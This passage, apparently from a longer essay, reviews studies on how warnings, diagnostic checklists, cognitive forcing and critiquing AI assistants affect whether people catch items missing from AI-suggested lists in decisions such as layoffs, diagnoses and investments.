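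Warnings did little to prevent omissions in the flight experiment or to help the BCG consultants. The internship students may have done better because they had a specific gap to fill and blank lines to write on, while the others had only a general reason to distrust the aid. The students also needed only to search their own minds. People can recover objectives this way, but not facts or laws they have never heard of. In the layoff case, a warning might prompt the manager to add "treat the people who left in March fairly", but the manager wouldn't learn about the 90-day rule from it.

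Bond and colleagues recommend that people list their own objectives, try to roughly double the number, and only then consult a ready-made list if one exists. For a group decision, each member should do this before any discussion. Simon and Siebert's procedure also begins with a human list, for a similar reason. Bond and colleagues' experiment supports the warning and the targets more directly than listing objectives before consulting a list, because no participant started from a long ready-made list.

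The warning might not work as well beside an AI list. The students were extending their own lists, and people may feel less able or less obliged to extend one from an AI system. A claim that the list covers less than half of what matters could also be false, since some AI lists are nearly complete.

### Checklists that leave out the answer

Unlike a warning, a checklist can include something the manager didn't know. Most of the evidence on checklists comes from medicine. A general checklist reminds doctors of steps, such as considering alternatives before settling on a diagnosis, while a differential diagnosis checklist names particular conditions.

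Results are mixed. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, covers four checklist studies.

In two Canadian studies of heart conditions, doctors diagnosed more accurately with a checklist, and a study in emergency care concluded that checklists could prevent errors by including additional possibilities. In a fourth study, a symptom checklist made no difference compared with usual care. *Diagnostic Errors* also found no significant difference between trainees in oral and maxillofacial surgery who used checklists and those who didn't.

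The timing of the checklist may matter. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* cites studies in which clinicians made fewer errors when they used a checklist to check a diagnosis they had already made. Some of these may be the same heart studies. The relative benefit did not depend on the clinicians' expertise.

A checklist can also be incomplete. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of such gaps in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*. In their study, 90 medical students in Berlin diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. Some students received a checklist of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the correct one for only three of the patients. The researchers told them that the answer might not be on the list. These students also had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered, and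 another group did this without a checklist.

| Aid | Correct diagnosis | Confidence, from 10 to 100 | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 59 | 2:59 |
| Write down and rank alternatives | 53% | 65 | 3:28 |
| The same, plus a checklist with the answer | 75% | 73 | 3:52 |
| The same, plus a checklist without the answer | 43% | 68 | 4:20 |

The checklist helped students a great deal when it contained the answer, but it did not help them find answers it left out. When the answer was missing, students with the checklist did slightly worse than those with no aid, though the difference was not statistically significant.

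Suppose that a checklist contains the correct diagnosis in a share c of cases. Students with the checklist would do better than students with no aid whenever

0.75c + 0.43(1 − c) > 0.49

which is true if c is above about 19%. A fairly incomplete checklist can therefore be worth using. This calculation assumes that the diagnoses it leaves out are no harder than the others, and in practice they may be the rare ones.

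The confidence figures are the closest evidence that people take a checklist for complete. Adjusted for how hard the cases were and whether the answer was right, students with a checklist were about ten points more confident than students without any aid, even when the correct diagnosis was missing from the list. Writing down alternatives may account for much of this, because students who only did that were about six points more confident than those without any aid, although this increase wasn't statistically significant. Students could also be confident in a diagnosis without believing that the list was complete.

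Students whose checklist lacked the correct diagnosis still wrote it down in 66% of cases, compared with 69% for students without a checklist. But they chose it as their final answer in only 43% of cases, compared with 53%. The experiment was too small to establish that this second gap is real. If it is, the checklist made students less willing to choose a diagnosis they had thought of. Some of the mammogram readers may have made a similar mistake with unmarked cancers.

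Checklists appeal to companies mainly because they can preserve what somebody learned from an earlier mistake. A company that has mishandled a staged layoff can add a line about other job cuts in the past 90 days, and the next manager will see it without having to know the law. The checklist will be less useful for problems the company has never had.

### Making people think before they see the answer

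Cognitive forcing makes people reason for themselves before or while they use advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it before chatbots were widely used. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements.

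On a quarter of the questions, the AI failed to recognise the ingredient that people needed to replace and recommended replacing another one, although the photograph still showed the missing ingredient on the plate. Because the wrong advice began with an omission from a list, the experiment is relevant to managers even though it was about meals.

Some people saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table shows what happened when the AI had missed the main ingredient.

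| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best replacement overall | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Cognitive forcing made people rely less on the AI's wrong choice of ingredient and recovered nearly half of the accuracy they had lost, but they still did much worse than people with no AI. For the complete replacement, reliance on wrong advice fell less, from 30% to 26%, and the drop was not statistically significant.

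The experiment found no significant differences between the three kinds of forcing, so it offers no evidence that deciding first works better than a short wait. Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy. People who had AI chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it, compared with 42% for people who had no AI. These averages imply that forcing made people about five percentage points less accurate when the AI was right, which roughly offset the gain when it was wrong.

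Buçinca and colleagues have mixed evidence for a point they emphasise, that people disliked the more effective designs. People rated these forcing designs as significantly more complex. They also gave them lower average ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system, but those differences weren't significant. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose an aid by asking its managers which one they preferred could easily pick a less effective one.

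Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort made significantly more fully correct replacements with forcing, while the improvement for others was too small to be reliable. Both groups got better at spotting the ingredient the AI had missed.

None of this shows that cognitive forcing would lengthen a manager's list, because the photograph contained everything people needed and only one ingredient mattered. A manager who writes down a decision before consulting an AI system has to find an unknown number of factors by searching memory and files and asking colleagues.

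### An assistant that comments on the manager's reasoning

A designer can change what the AI's advice is about instead of delaying it. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants based on GPT-4o. One recommended investments at the press of a button. The other asked users to write down their plans and reasons, then commented on them. The researchers instructed it to point out blind spots without recommending particular investments.

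The 21 participants, most of whom had investing experience, built a portfolio for an imaginary, rather cautious 40-year-old. They chose from 31 funds, and each person used both assistants in a random order.

| Measure | Recommending assistant | Commenting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds looked at, out of 31 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Said it gave new insights | 67% | 52% |
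| Felt confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the results | 43% | 67% |

People looked at about 50% more funds with the commenting assistant, which is the closest this experiment came to measuring how widely they searched. Most of that increase may have come from having to write a plan, rather than from the comments. Participants spent over eight minutes writing their plans before they saw any comments, and about 77% of their eventual trades were already in those plans.

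The recommending assistant gave people a stronger sense of having learned something new and left them more confident. Their satisfaction fell sharply when they saw how the investments had performed. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on the assistant too much, or felt less ownership of the decision and blamed the assistant for bad results. The results came from invented prices, so satisfaction is a poor measure of how good the decisions were. Both assistants tended to improve diversification, the commenting one slightly more across countries and the recommending one slightly more across industries.

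All these differences are tentative, because the study had only 21 participants (67% and 52% are 14 and 11 people) and the researchers deliberately reported only descriptive statistics. Eleven people preferred recommendations and ten preferred comments.

The interviews also suggest a problem with thinking first. Participants with rough plans said the comments helped them, while those with detailed plans tended to stick to their plans. One admitted to "looking for sentences confirming my strategy". Writing a plan first can keep people from settling on the AI's ideas too early, but they may settle on their own instead. Managers might therefore do better to bring the AI a rough list of considerations than a nearly finished decision, although the study didn't compare the two.

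In Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, the AI and the user discuss their disagreements one dimension at a time.

 

In one approach, people first give their own view of each dimension, such as an applicant's academic record or research ability, and then either they or the AI can change their assessment. In an exploratory test on graduate admissions, this improved accuracy and led to more appropriate reliance on the AI than ordinary explanations did. The researchers chose cases that both people and the AI found difficult. The reported gains are in how well people weighed the evidence, and don't show whether anyone thought of a missing dimension.

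### Critical notes beside the AI's suggestions

A more direct challenge is to print criticism next to the AI's list. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 people who used AI to draw up shortlists. Managers do similar work when they decide which job applicants to interview. The AI suggested factors for ranking the options, and one group also saw a note of up to two sentences on each factor's risks, biases or limitations.

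Drosos and colleagues conclude that the notes can prompt critical thinking. People's responses depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much they knew about it, how responsible they felt and whether a note suggested something they could act on. The researchers studied people's experience and reasoning and left measuring the notes' impact to future work, so the experiment doesn't show that people found more factors or followed bad advice less often.

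*Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) builds on this idea and says earlier research has shown that such notes can make users examine AI output more closely. For shortlisting, that claim is based on a small study.

Each note is attached to a factor already on the list, which limits how much the notes can help users find omissions. A user who reads that ranking applicants by years of experience penalises people who changed careers might think of adding transferable skills. But the notes don't cover factors unrelated to anything on the list.

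The notes could even make a partial list look more complete, because a list that comes with its own criticism may seem already reviewed. Drosos and colleagues cite earlier research on a chatbot that helped researchers think about the risks of their work. The chatbot made their statements more critical, but it could also become their only source of guidance and give them "a false sense of due diligence".

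A note about the whole list would avoid the placement problem. It could say that lists like this often leave out important factors, then ask the manager to add three before continuing. This would combine the warning that worked for the internship students with the timing of the notes in the shortlisting experiment. To test this, researchers would have to count the relevant factors managers add, not just ask them whether the note made them think.
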